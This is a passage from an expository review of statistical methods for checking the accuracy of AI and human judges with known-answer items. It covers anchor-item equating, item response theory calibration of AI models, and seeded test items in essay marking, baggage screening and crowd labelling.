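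*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a partial answer. With 19 reward models as judges, a stronger model's wrong answers passed a fixed cut-off more often than a weaker model's. The effect disappeared when the researchers set a separate cut-off for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The stronger model's answers may simply have scored higher whether they were right or wrong. An auditor could make the same adjustment, but only with answers from the stronger model that are known to be correct.

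Average accuracy can give bad predictions even within checkable tasks. Suppose a judge is always right on half of the items and tosses a coin on the rest, so that its overall accuracy is 75%. A majority of nine votes by that judge would still be right 75% of the time, because on the coin-toss items a majority of nine is right half the time, just as a single vote is. A forecast that assumed 75% accuracy on every item would put the figure at 95%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found a similar effect on mathematics problems, where a single vote accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and nine votes accepted 53.4%. Forecasts from the judges' pooled accuracy were biased, and calculating task by task removed the bias.

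All of these studies check their predictions against answer keys, so none of them tests predictions about work for which nobody can write a key. An auditor can still use their method by estimating the judge's accuracy on the easier keyed items, predicting its accuracy on harder ones and on another model's errors, and only then checking the keys. If the predictions are wrong, the auditor has no reason to trust them on work without keys. If they are right, that supports a short extrapolation to similar work, but not to a different kind of task.

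### Validating a judge without a key

The obvious substitute for a key is agreement among several judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges made the same mistakes and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. With n judges and an average correlation of r, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

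n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which here gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

Judges can also agree because they nearly always give the same verdict. Two judges that each called a random 95% of outputs safe would agree 90.5% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found such inflated agreement in safety ratings and recommends also reporting a figure corrected for chance. Agreement can fall when judges get better information. The judges in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) agreed on 79% of verdicts when they could see the correct answer and on 93% when they couldn't, because without the answer the prompt led them to use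 a narrower range of verdicts.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare the safety of AI models in Norwegian, for which no labelled test existed. Without answer keys for individual items, they tested whether their scoring system could distinguish ordinary models from copies whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed, a comparison in which they already knew which model should score as safer. They also checked that scores depended more on the model under test than on the models that questioned and judged it, and that scores stabilised over repeated runs.

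The system passed, with a randomly chosen run of an ordinary model outscoring a randomly chosen run of an altered one at least 89% of the time when the questioner and judge were among the larger local models. After ten runs, scores were stable to within about one point in 100. But removing refusals is a drastic change, and a judge that detects it could still miss the subtler differences between two models a buyer is considering. Gautam and colleagues say the tests don't prove that the score reflects safety in actual use.

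They also compared their local judges with GPT-5. The smallest gave a low-severity or passing verdict in 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated as critical or high, while two larger ones did so in about 10%. This comparison is useful for choosing a judge, but it treats GPT-5's verdicts as the correct answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes how judges were selected for an AI dental hygiene coach. It acknowledges that the screening can't show whether any of them is correct, and describes a plan to bring in human experts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the more general point that an auditor can learn whether a judge depends on the wording of its instructions by varying the wording, but needs correct labels to learn how often it is right.

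Those labels need not be complete. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who can't identify the right answer but can say that one of the options is definitely wrong. A heart specialist, for instance, may not know what a patient has but can rule out heart failure. Suppose each question has K options and the expert rules out one of the K − 1 wrong ones at random. A judge that answers wrongly will then have chosen the ruled-out option with probability 1/(K − 1), so

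error rate = (K − 1) × share of answers that the expert ruled out

If an expert has ruled out one wrong option on each four-option question and a judge picks that option 5% of the time, the judge's error rate is about 15%, because there are three wrong options. To get the same precision as with a full answer key, the auditor needs a little over three times as many questions at that error rate. The estimate assumes that the expert chose at random which wrong option to rule out. Experts probably find it easiest to rule out the most obviously wrong option. If they do, the estimate will be too low, because a competent judge will seldom pick that option.

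## Simulation studies of anchor items

Most researchers who tested AI judges measured each judge once, on one set of items. An auditor who repeats the measurement every quarter will want to replace some items in case judges learn them, and the new set is unlikely to be exactly as hard as the old one.

Suppose judge A answers 100 known-answer items in the first quarter and judge B answers 100 in the second. Forty of the items appear in both sets.

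| | Judge A, first quarter | Judge B, second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 items | 85 right | 80 right |
| The 40 shared items | 32 (80%) | 34 (85%) |
| The 60 other items | 53 (88%) | 46 (77%) |

Judge A has the better total, but judge B did better on the shared items, which suggests that the second quarter's new items were harder. The auditor still can't say which judge is better, because a gap of two items out of 40 (5 percentage points) has a standard error of about 8 percentage points and could easily be chance.

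Testing specialists call this arrangement the non-equivalent groups with anchor test (NEAT) design. *Impacts of Differences in Group Abilities and Anchor Test Features* (Laukaityte and Wiberg, 2024) describes it as two groups of test takers, possibly of different ability, who take different test forms and a common anchor block. The anchor block lets an analyst separate differences between the groups from differences between the forms. If the groups were drawn at random from the same population, the analyst could match scores on the two forms by percentile rank, without anchors.

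An auditor of AI judges can instead run both judges on both sets of items. That works as long as the older model is still available and the older items haven't leaked.

### Linking two sets by the difficulty of their anchors

To link the sets with item response theory, the auditor needs several judges in each quarter. Suppose the auditor fits the Rasch model separately to each quarter's answers, and the software sets the average ability of each quarter's judges to zero. Five anchor items get these difficulties:

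| Anchor | First quarter | Second quarter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.10 | −0.36 | 0.46 |

If the shared items haven't changed, they look easier in the second quarter only because that quarter's judges are better by 0.46 on average. Adding 0.46 to every ability and difficulty from the second quarter puts them on the first quarter's scale. A judge at 0.8 in the second quarter is then at 1.26, ahead of a judge who was at 1.0 in the first. On an item of difficulty 0, their chances of answering correctly are 78% and 73%.

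In the two-parameter model the unit of the scale can differ too, so the link needs a slope as well as a constant:

b₁ = A × b₂ + B

The simplest choice for A is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties on the first scale divided by that on the second. B is then the mean of b₁ minus A times the mean of b₂. In the example, A is 1.05 and B is 0.48, which puts the second judge at 1.32 instead of 1.26.

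One bad anchor affects every judge's score. If anchor 5 had leaked before the second quarter and become another 1.0 easier, the mean difference would be 0.66, and every judge in the second quarter would seem 0.2 better than it was. With 20 anchors the same leak would add only 0.05. (Auditors can check for anchors that have changed, but the check also works better with more anchors.)

Agencies that report total scores often link them without item response theory. In chained equating, the analyst matches a total on the first form to the anchor score with the same percentile rank in the first group, then matches that anchor score to a total on the second form in the second group. In post-stratification, the analyst reweights the groups until their anchor scores have the same distribution. Post-stratification assumes that test takers with the same anchor score would do equally well on the rest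 of a form, whichever group they came from. According to the research Laukaityte and Wiberg review, traditional post-stratification tends to have more bias than chaining when the groups differ a lot, but less random error. An auditor comparing this year's AI models with much weaker ones from two years ago would have more reason to worry about the bias. However, percentile ranks are not very informative with only a dozen judges in each group.

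### The length of the anchor block

In *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026) review the advice on how many anchor items to use. A rule of thumb from 1971 is to use 20 anchor items, or 20% of the test if that is more. In a 1988 comparison with 45 unshared items, blocks of 10 to 30 anchors worked well, but a block of five didn't. A 1996 study of 60-item tests got similar results with 12, 20 and 30 anchors. In *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results*, Ricker and von Davier (2007) found that bias tended to grow as the anchor block got shorter, though some methods were less sensitive to this than others.

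The largest comparison uses real answers instead of simulated ones. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, took 1,000 examinations with at least 5,000 candidates each and split each one into two overlapping forms. They sampled between 50 and 2,000 candidates for each form, linked the forms by 69 methods, and compared the results with the relationship between the forms across all the candidates. They measured error as the average gap between the sample result and the full-data relationship, as a percentage of the maximum mark.

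A longer anchor block helped most when the groups differed and the samples were large. With one common method and groups about 0.8 standard deviations apart, increasing the overlap between forms from 18% to 40% reduced the median error from 6.5% to 3.3% with 2,000 candidates per form. With 50 per form, the error fell only from 8.1% to 6.8%. With random groups of 2,000, the longer block changed the error by less than 0.1 points.

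The choice of method mattered more in small samples. These are the average errors of the best method in each case, with a 25% overlap:

| Candidates per form | Groups 0.8 SD apart | Groups 0.4 SD apart | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.86% | 2.55% | 2.08% |
| 100 | 2.47% | 2.07% | 1.65% |
| 500 | 1.73% | 1.18% | 0.87% |
| 2,000 | 1.40% | 0.81% | 0.44% |

With 50 or 100 candidates, the best methods were mostly simple, such as a version of the Rasch model or a curve that matches the two forms' minimum, maximum and mean scores. More complex item response models did better with 500 or more candidates, unless the groups were random. Assuming that the forms were equally hard was consistently worse than at least one alternative. So an auditor with 50 judges has good reason to adjust for difficulty using a simple method rather than an elaborate model.

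### Whether the anchors must copy the test's spread of difficulty

Testing agencies traditionally make the anchor block a "minitest", with the same mix of content and the same average and spread of difficulty as the full test. In *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating* (2006), Sinharay and Holland found that anchors with a narrower spread of difficulty seemed to link tests about as accurately as minitests. In *The Correlation Between the Scores of a Test and an Anchor Test* (2006), they showed that scores on such anchors also correlate more highly with scores on the whole test than minitest scores do. A block of medium-difficulty items became known as a "miditest".

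The information formula may explain why this works. Under the Rasch model, five anchors of difficulty 0 provide 1.25 units of information about a test taker of ability 0, while five anchors at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 provide 0.85. For a test taker of ability 2, the spread-out anchors provide more information, 0.61 units compared with 0.52. A miditest therefore measures the middle of the group more precisely and the extremes less precisely, and most test takers are near the middle.

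In *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating* (2012), Sinharay, Haberman and colleagues derived the advantage in correlation mathematically for several item response models. Trierweiler, Lewis and Smith objected in 2016 that a miditest doesn't generally give the highest correlation. Sinharay replied in 2018 that some of the situations they described were unrealistic and that both kinds of block could be useful.

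Other simulations mostly support relaxing the old rule. In *Equating With Miditests Using IRT*, Fitzpatrick and Skorupski (2016) found that miditests did about as well as minitests in most conditions. In *The Effect of Mini and Midi Anchor Tests on Test Equating*, Akın Arıkan and Gelbal (2018) found that miditests generally did better. In Laukaityte and Wiberg's simulation, a wider spread of anchor difficulty increased both bias and random error, as did easier anchors.

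This is somewhat useful to an auditor, because the anchor block can leave out the hardest items, whose keys are the least certain. But a miditest has the same average difficulty as the full set. If the judges get 90% of the full set right, items of average difficulty are too easy to tell them apart well, and the auditor should probably choose somewhat harder anchors. The results also concern only the spread of difficulty, so if the judges check both arithmetic and citations, the anchors still need to include both.

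The choice of judges matters as well as the choice of anchors. When Laukaityte and Wiberg linked two test forms using only weak test takers, the random error was large at high scores. When they used only strong test takers, it was large at low scores. An auditor who calibrates anchors only on the best AI models will have trouble placing a small, cheap model on the same scale.

### How many respondents item parameters need

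Benton and Carroll linked scores on whole forms. Weber and colleagues examined the harder task of recovering the parameters of individual items. They generated answers from invented abilities and item parameters, then tried to recover those values from the answers alone. Each trial linked three test sets of 20 to 80 items. Anchors made up 5% to 25% of each set, and samples had 25, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 respondents.

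Samples of fewer than 100 respondents gave inadequate results. With 25 or 50 respondents, the fitting program often failed to find a solution, especially for longer tests, and its success rate fell as low as 36%. With 100 respondents it succeeded at least 98% of the time, but the estimated discriminations correlated with the true ones at only 0.47, compared with 0.73 for 500 respondents.

With 100 respondents, the estimated difficulties and abilities already correlated highly with their true values, but reducing the errors in the estimates to an acceptable size took at least 500. An auditor who only wants to rank judges therefore needs fewer respondents than one who wants to know whether a judge's ability rose by 0.3. Weber and colleagues recommend at least 500 respondents per test form for high-stakes uses. They cite the usual rules of thumb of 500 for the two-parameter model and 1,000 for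 the three-parameter model.

Doubling the share of anchors improved the recovery of discriminations and abilities, but with diminishing returns, and a longer test could partly make up for having few anchors. The choice among five linking methods had a fairly small effect. Guessing had a larger one, with each increase of 10 percentage points in the chance of guessing right reducing the correlation between true and estimated values by 0.08 for discriminations and 0.06 for difficulties. The highest guessing rate in the simulation was 25%, half the rate for a judge guessing between "correct" and "incorrect", so auditors who use yes/no items probably need even more respondents.

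These results are compatible with Benton and Carroll obtaining usable links from 50 candidates, because errors in individual item parameters partly cancel out in a total score and the Rasch model has no discrimination parameters to estimate.

### Fixed parameter calibration for AI models

Examinations have thousands of test takers and perhaps 40 items, whereas AI benchmarks often have thousands of items and a few dozen or a few hundred models. New datasets also keep being released, and running every old model on each one is expensive.

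Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, adapted a method from educational testing called fixed parameter calibration. They use a two-parameter model with several abilities for each AI model, written as a vector θ. The chance of a correct answer to item i is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aᵢ · θ + dᵢ)))

where aᵢ holds the item's discrimination on each ability and dᵢ is higher for easier items. The method has four steps:

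1. Fit the model to the first dataset, using the answers of a group of reference models.
2. Sort the items into clusters with similar parameters and keep the most typical item of each cluster as an anchor. The anchors' parameters never change after this.
3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate its items' parameters from the reference models' answers while holding the old anchors fixed, then choose anchors from the new dataset in the same way.
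4. Give a new AI model only the anchors, estimate its abilities from them, and predict its accuracy on all the items.

The alternative, refitting everything whenever a dataset arrives, was no more accurate and required more resources with each dataset. It also changes the scale, so old ability estimates can't be compared with new ones.

Habba and colleagues tested the method on 395 AI models and six datasets from a public leaderboard, and on 428 models and the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. An earlier method, *tinyBenchmarks*, had an error of about 2% with 100 chosen examples, but for a fixed collection of benchmarks.

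The gain over a random sample is modest at this size. For an AI model with 80% accuracy, the plain percentage correct on 100 random items is off by about 3.2 points on average. Rankings tell much the same story. The figures below are correlations between the predicted ranking and the ranking on all the items:

| Suite | Anchors per dataset | Random sample | Fixed parameter calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
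| Leaderboard | 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Leaderboard | 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Leaderboard | 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| MMLU | 10 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| MMLU | 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| MMLU | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The method needed many reference models. On the leaderboard, results were unstable with 25 models, and the errors became reliably small only with about 100. On MMLU, 25 were enough, but Habba and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction generally takes at least dozens of them.

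In Habba and colleagues' datasets, choosing the most discriminating items as anchors gave substantially larger errors than choosing one from each cluster. The most discriminating items in those datasets were bunched in a narrow region. Weber and colleagues recommend highly discriminating anchors, but their simulation drew difficulty independently of discrimination, so the anchors still covered a range of difficulty. Anchors also need to resemble the whole dataset if they are used to predict accuracy on it, but not if they are only used to link two scales. An auditor who wants to do both should first spread the anchors over the range of difficulty, then prefer the more discriminating items within each part of it.

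The experiment simulated the arrival of new datasets by adding existing ones in random order, so it doesn't test whether anchors keep their parameters over the years. A method that never updates those parameters depends on their staying the same.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the idea in *Growing Pains* to AI models that judge hate speech instead of answering questions. It first fits a Rasch-type model to people's ratings of online comments. It then fixes each comment's score and each rating question's difficulty at the values estimated from those ratings, and uses the AI models' ratings to estimate only the remaining parameters. An auditor can therefore place even a few AI judges on a scale, because many human raters have already supplied the fixed values. But what is hard for people may not be hard for AI models, as Cong and colleagues found with news summaries.

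### Generating new items near a model's limit

Fixed anchors lose their value when a new AI model gets nearly all of them right. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) keep the old anchors and generate harder items as needed. One of their four tests measures how well AI models follow instructions, using items that combine a writing request with constraints such as a length limit.

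Nine reference models attempted each candidate item 40 times. Wang and colleagues kept the 183 items that at least one reference model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, and estimated their difficulties with the Rasch model. A new model answers these anchors first. If its estimated ability lies outside the range of the reference models, a search program tries new combinations of requests and constraints on it and gives each one a score of

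1 − 2 × |pass rate − 0.5|

An item scores 1 if the model passes it half the time and 0 if the model always or never passes it. The program is more likely to choose requests and constraints that have scored well before, and it adds constraints when items are too easy. Running the reference models on the new items then places those items on the old scale.

The reference models' abilities ranged from −1.25 to 0.96. Falcon-H1R-7B's estimated ability was 1.38 on the anchors and 1.76 after the program added 49 new items. The reported standard error of the second estimate was only 0.028, much smaller than the change, because the calculation treats the items' difficulties as known. Those difficulties are uncertain because they were estimated from nine weaker models.

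Wang and colleagues measured this weakness by leaving out one reference model at a time. Half of the difficulty estimates on the instruction test shifted by more than 0.12, and one in twenty shifted by more than 0.52, enough to change a 50% chance of passing to about 63%. Across their four tests, the typical shift was 2.5 to 3.6 times what random variation in the attempts would produce, so more attempts by the same nine models would not have removed it. But the errors largely cancelled out over a whole set of anchors, and the omitted model's estimated ability on the instruction test never changed by more than 0.045.

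A program can check whether a reply meets a length limit, so new items that test this have reliable keys. An auditor of judges could follow Litvak and make planted errors subtler until the judge starts to miss them, but the keys would then be less certain. For a judge that can guess on yes/no items, the target accuracy should be about 81% instead of 50%.

### A dozen judges

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods of estimating item response model parameters on simulated answers. The simulations covered 18,000 conditions under three item response models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six popular AI benchmarks. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster methods gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities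 didn't follow a bell curve.

Both conditions are likely in an audit. A dozen AI judges might consist of eight similar models from two companies, three weak ones and one very strong one. By comparison, the calibration in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used 192 AI models.

A small panel of judges gives imprecise estimates of item difficulty. For judges of similar ability, the standard error of an item's difficulty is about 1 divided by the square root of N × P × (1 − P), where N is the number of judges and P is their chance of getting the item right. With 12 judges, the standard error is 0.58 for an item with P = 0.5 and 0.96 for an item with P = 0.9. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 400 judges for the first item and 1,100 for the second. There is also a 28% chance that all 12 judges would get the second item right, in which case the Rasch model would have no finite estimate of its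 difficulty. Running each judge many times doesn't solve this, for the reason that Wang and colleagues' nine models illustrate.

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) reports estimating useful item parameters from the answers of only five AI models. Its method gets more information from each multiple-choice answer by recording which wrong option a model chose as well as whether it was wrong. This won't help with a judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect", because each item then has only one wrong option.

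With so few judges, the percentage correct on a block of items that every judge has answered is usually safer than an ability estimate. It loses no information compared with the Rasch model, which always gives the same ability to judges who answer the same items and get the same number right. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) found that Rasch abilities were effectively identical to the usual leaderboard scores on the same test set.

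*Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, points out that the two-parameter model can give different abilities to two AI models with equal accuracy if they miss items with different discriminations. Suppose there are ten items of difficulty 0, five with a discrimination of 0.5 and five with a discrimination of 2. A judge that misses two of the weakly discriminating items gets an ability of 1.8, and a judge that misses two of the strongly discriminating items gets 0.45, though both scored 80%. The difference may be real if the discriminations are right. But Weber and colleagues recovered discriminations worst, and with a dozen judges the gap could be mostly noise.

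Percentage scores mislead when judges have answered different items. In a simulation, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that simple averages ranked systems badly when each had answered only part of a test whose items varied greatly in difficulty, while a two-parameter model recovered the true order. The simulated answers came from the same type of model, which gave that model an advantage, and according to the paper, tests on real data are still needed. An auditor with a dozen judges can avoid the problem by comparing percentages only on items that all of them answered.

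Comparing judges from different quarters only on shared items wastes data if there are few of them. Suppose 12 judges in each quarter answer 200 items, 40 of which are shared between quarters, and get about 90% right. Comparing one judge from each quarter on only the shared items gives a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points. The auditor could instead compare each judge with the others in its quarter on all 200 items, and use the shared items only to link the two groups. Under the Rasch model, this reduces the standard error to about 3.6 points, provided the shared items haven't changed. Reusing all 200 items would reduce it to 3 points without any model, but would give every item another chance to leak.

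Auditors of human annotators may have more choice. A company with 600 raters could estimate item difficulties reasonably well, and perhaps discriminations too. It could then hold those values fixed and estimate each new rater's ability from a few dozen items.

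## Records from workplaces that seed known-answer items

Essay-marking companies, airports and crowdsourcing platforms have long mixed known-answer items into the work of their human judges. They have far more judges than most auditors of AI systems do, and their records cover months or years of real work.

The table compares how these workplaces seed known-answer items. The essay column mainly describes an American testing programme from *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022). Much of the baggage column comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), a study of one European airport. The last column describes the crowdsourcing platform in Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*.

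| | Essay marking | Baggage screening | Crowd labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the key | Experts, who score the response in advance | The software, which inserts the threat itself | The customer who posts the job |
| How often items appear | 5% of responses | 1–4% of bags | In an opening quiz, then as often as the customer chooses |
| Feedback to the judge | Later, from a supervisor | Immediate | Immediate, unless the customer hides the answers |
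| What follows a failure | Supervisors reread the rater's work and may retrain or dismiss the rater | Extra training and a test before returning to work | Removal from the job |
| How items retire | A scored response is useful only while the test question is in use | The airport replaces at least 10% of images a year | Customers edit or disable items that many workers miss or contest |

### Essay marking

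About 1.7 million students took the programme's English tests in spring 2017. The scoring software added responses that experts had already scored, known as validity responses or validity papers, to the raters' queues unannounced. The 1,329 raters gave these responses 644,670 scores, or about 485 per rater. That is roughly five times the number the square-root rule would give for the same workload.

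Raters awarded 0, 1 or 2 points, and their scores differed from the experts' by 0.15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.38. These figures imply that the raters matched the experts about 86% of the time and were off by two points about 1% of the time.

The programme also had a second rater score 15% of the responses. This check doesn't need an expert, but the Center for Assessment warns that agreement between raters can't show how inaccurate they are.

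Accuracy varied relatively little between raters but considerably between responses. A rater's result on a short test therefore depends heavily on which responses it includes, and a supervisor comparing two raters should give them the same ones. With about 43 scores per validity response, a programme can also look for wrong keys among the responses that most raters score above the key or most score below it.

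In an earlier study that the paper cites, length and variety of vocabulary accounted for 25% of the variation in how easy essays were to score. Short essays with a varied vocabulary were easier. An auditor can measure both features without an answer key, and so can check that the known-answer items are about as long and as varied in vocabulary as the rest.

If many raters score the same responses incorrectly, the problem may lie more with the scoring guide than with the raters. In an example from the Center for Assessment, a guide awarded 3 points for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with details that "clearly support the argument". The revised version asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Such changes improved agreement between raters by up to 30%.

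The raters' accuracy as a group did not change over time, though the evening shift was slightly less accurate than the day shift. Individual raters' accuracy varied from day to day, which is a reason to keep testing them. Large essay-scoring programmes typically make raters pass a short calibration test before every shift. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) describes calibration at ETS as a control on rater drift, meaning changes in how raters interpret and use the scoring criteria.

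Raters' results on qualifying tests predicted their later accuracy, but their experience and education did not. An employer choosing raters should therefore give more weight to a test on the actual task than to a CV.

### Baggage screening

Threat image projection is software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software shows whether the threat was a test. A screener's hit rate is the share of these projected threats they catch. Under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate is too low must get more training.

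Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, asked whether the hit rate is good enough for such decisions. They followed 333 cabin-baggage screeners for seven months, with a projected threat in one bag out of 50, and compared each screener's hit rates on even and odd days. The two rates would be highly correlated if they mostly reflected skill, but the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with all seven. Comparing successive periods of one to three months gave correlations between 0.32 and 0.58.

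These figures understate the reliability of the full record, because each half contains only half of the images. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r:

new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 2, a correlation of 0.33 becomes a reliability of 0.50, and 0.58 becomes 0.73. Buser and colleagues cite recommended minimums of 0.7 for a first indication and 0.8 for decisions that affect the person. Even the higher reliability is too low to justify retraining or dismissing a screener on the hit rate alone.

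The images were probably too easy. Nearly everyone had a high hit rate, perhaps because the screeners had already worked with the same image library for several weeks. Hofer and Schwaninger also studied 74 hold-baggage screeners, who saw harder images. For this group, the correlation between even and odd days was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. But the hold-baggage system also always showed a given threat in the same place in the same bag, which removed much of the luck in how well other objects hid it.

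Buser and colleagues had a much larger record of cabin screening, with nearly 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners over four years. They found that the Spearman–Brown formula accurately predicted how reliability rose with the number of images. These are the numbers of images that each screener would have needed:

| Half-year | Reliability of 0.7 | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.9 |
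|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Eighth | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

Screeners saw an average of 345 projected threats per half-year, and in the eighth half-year nobody saw as many as 728.

The requirement doubled because the screeners' scores rose. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores due to real differences between people, so it can fall even as each score becomes more precise. With 100 images, the standard error of a hit rate is about 3.6 percentage points if the true rate is 85% and 2.2 points if it is 95%. But the differences between screeners also shrink when everyone is close to 95%, and at this airport they shrank faster than the error did.

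Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images, with four views of each threat. At the average rate, a screener would have seen each threat once or twice a year, so some familiarity is plausible.

One recommendation is to replace easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. That would make differences between screeners easier to detect, but it would also make later scores look worse. The airport would need to keep some images unchanged as anchors to compare one year with the next.

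#### Hit rates and false alarms

A screener can raise their hit rate just by sounding the alarm more often. In the 2005 study of cabin screeners, individual screeners raised an alarm on between 0% and 19% of bags without a projected threat. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the software included bags with real prohibited items in this group.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to tell threats from harmless objects from the person's readiness to raise an alarm. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, recommends a measure called dₐ:

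dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a percentage into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The constant s accounts for bags with threats varying more in appearance than bags without them. Studies of X-ray inspection have found that a value of 0.6 fits well.

Suppose one screener catches 90% of threats and raises false alarms on 19% of harmless bags, while another catches 80% and raises false alarms on 2%. The second is better at telling threats from harmless bags (a dₐ of 2.5 against 2.2). According to the model, the second screener could also catch 90% by accepting false alarms on about 9% of harmless bags. An airport that looks only at hit rates would retrain the second screener instead of the first.

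#### How seeding changes detection

Real bombs and guns are extremely rare in passengers' bags, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) attributes this to a shift in response tendency. A screener who almost never sees a threat becomes less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon.

Projecting a threat image into one bag in 50 makes threats seem much more common to screeners. They should then catch more real threats, but also stop more harmless bags. Airports want this effect, but it means the hit rate is measured on screeners who expect test images. The rate would probably fall if the airport stopped projecting them.

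The effect also undermines the Rogan–Gladen correction's assumption that a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix of items changes. A human judge who learns from an audit set that half of the responses are wrong may become more suspicious than usual. An auditor who applies the error rates from that set to work in which only 1% of responses are wrong will then overestimate how many of the wrong ones the judge catches. Mixing a small proportion of known-answer items into the real work is safer.

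Feedback might also lead a screener who has just noticed something suspicious to let a real weapon through. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only when the software inserts them may assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that there was no test image.

#### Unrealistic images and covert tests

In the 2022 study of realism, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. They judged that 24% had visible artifacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these faults appeared in 34% of the images. That share was 8% for threats projected onto bags and 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray.

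The screeners had just spent an hour learning to recognise artifacts, so they probably noticed more than they would at work. When the researchers asked only whether an image looked artificial, the figure was 14%. Even so, unrealistic images can inflate the hit rate, either because screeners recognise the test or because an unrealistically placed threat, such as a gun on top of a purse, is easy to see. Checking how the software places threats in trays would remove many of these images.

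Airports can test whether these faults matter by covertly sending people through security with real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' hit rates on projected threats with the results of 1,184 of these tests. Screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items. A screener whose hit rate on projected threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of catching a smuggled item, which would raise the chance from 79% to about 85%.

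Few studies of known-answer items include a check as direct as this one, and the result gives some support for using the scores to rank screeners. But screeners did better on projected threats than on smuggled ones, so an airport shouldn't take the scores at face value. An earlier study, from 2017, had found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one data set and none in another.

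### Crowd labelling

Customers on crowdsourcing platforms don't know the workers, so the platforms use known-answer items to decide who may work. Mathews, Xie and He (2018) describe a typical arrangement in *SemStyle*. They used CrowdFlower to have people judge how well captions described pictures, and wrote answer keys for a small set of clear examples. Workers had to get at least 70% of these right. No worker saw the same known-answer item twice, so the number of items limited how much work each person could do.

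Mathews and colleagues revised or removed the few gold questions that workers consistently missed. They also added new ones from captions on which all three annotators agreed. Adding questions this way takes little work but favours easy cases, so the resulting gold set is better for catching people who click at random than for measuring judgment on borderline captions.

Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 gold questions per job, with equal numbers of yes and no answers if the questions are yes/no. Customers can accept more than one answer to a partly subjective question. Workers can contest an answer key, and the platform pauses the job if too many of them miss and contest the questions. If the customer then changes or disables a faulty question, Appen corrects the scores of workers who missed it and readmits those who failed because of it. An AI auditor could do the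 same by letting judges explain their disagreements and by rescoring every past audit when a key changes.

#### What a 70% threshold does

A pass threshold produces many errors on a short test, even though it looks objective. Suppose a worker must get at least seven of ten yes/no questions right. The last column is for a worker who takes two tests and has to pass only one. This is close to the rule for the essay raters, who had to match the experts on 70% of either of two sets of ten.

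| Worker's true accuracy | Passes one test | Passes at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 17% | 31% |
| 60% | 38% | 62% |
| 70% | 65% | 88% |
| 80% | 88% | 99% |
| 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

About one in six guessers passes the single test, while one in eight workers with a true accuracy of 80% fails it. With a second chance, most of the good workers who failed would pass, but so would nearly a third of all guessers over the two attempts. More questions would reduce both kinds of error.

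Appen removes any worker whose accuracy falls below the minimum at any time during the job and disregards all of that person's answers. A worker whose true accuracy is just above the minimum could lose a day's work through bad luck.

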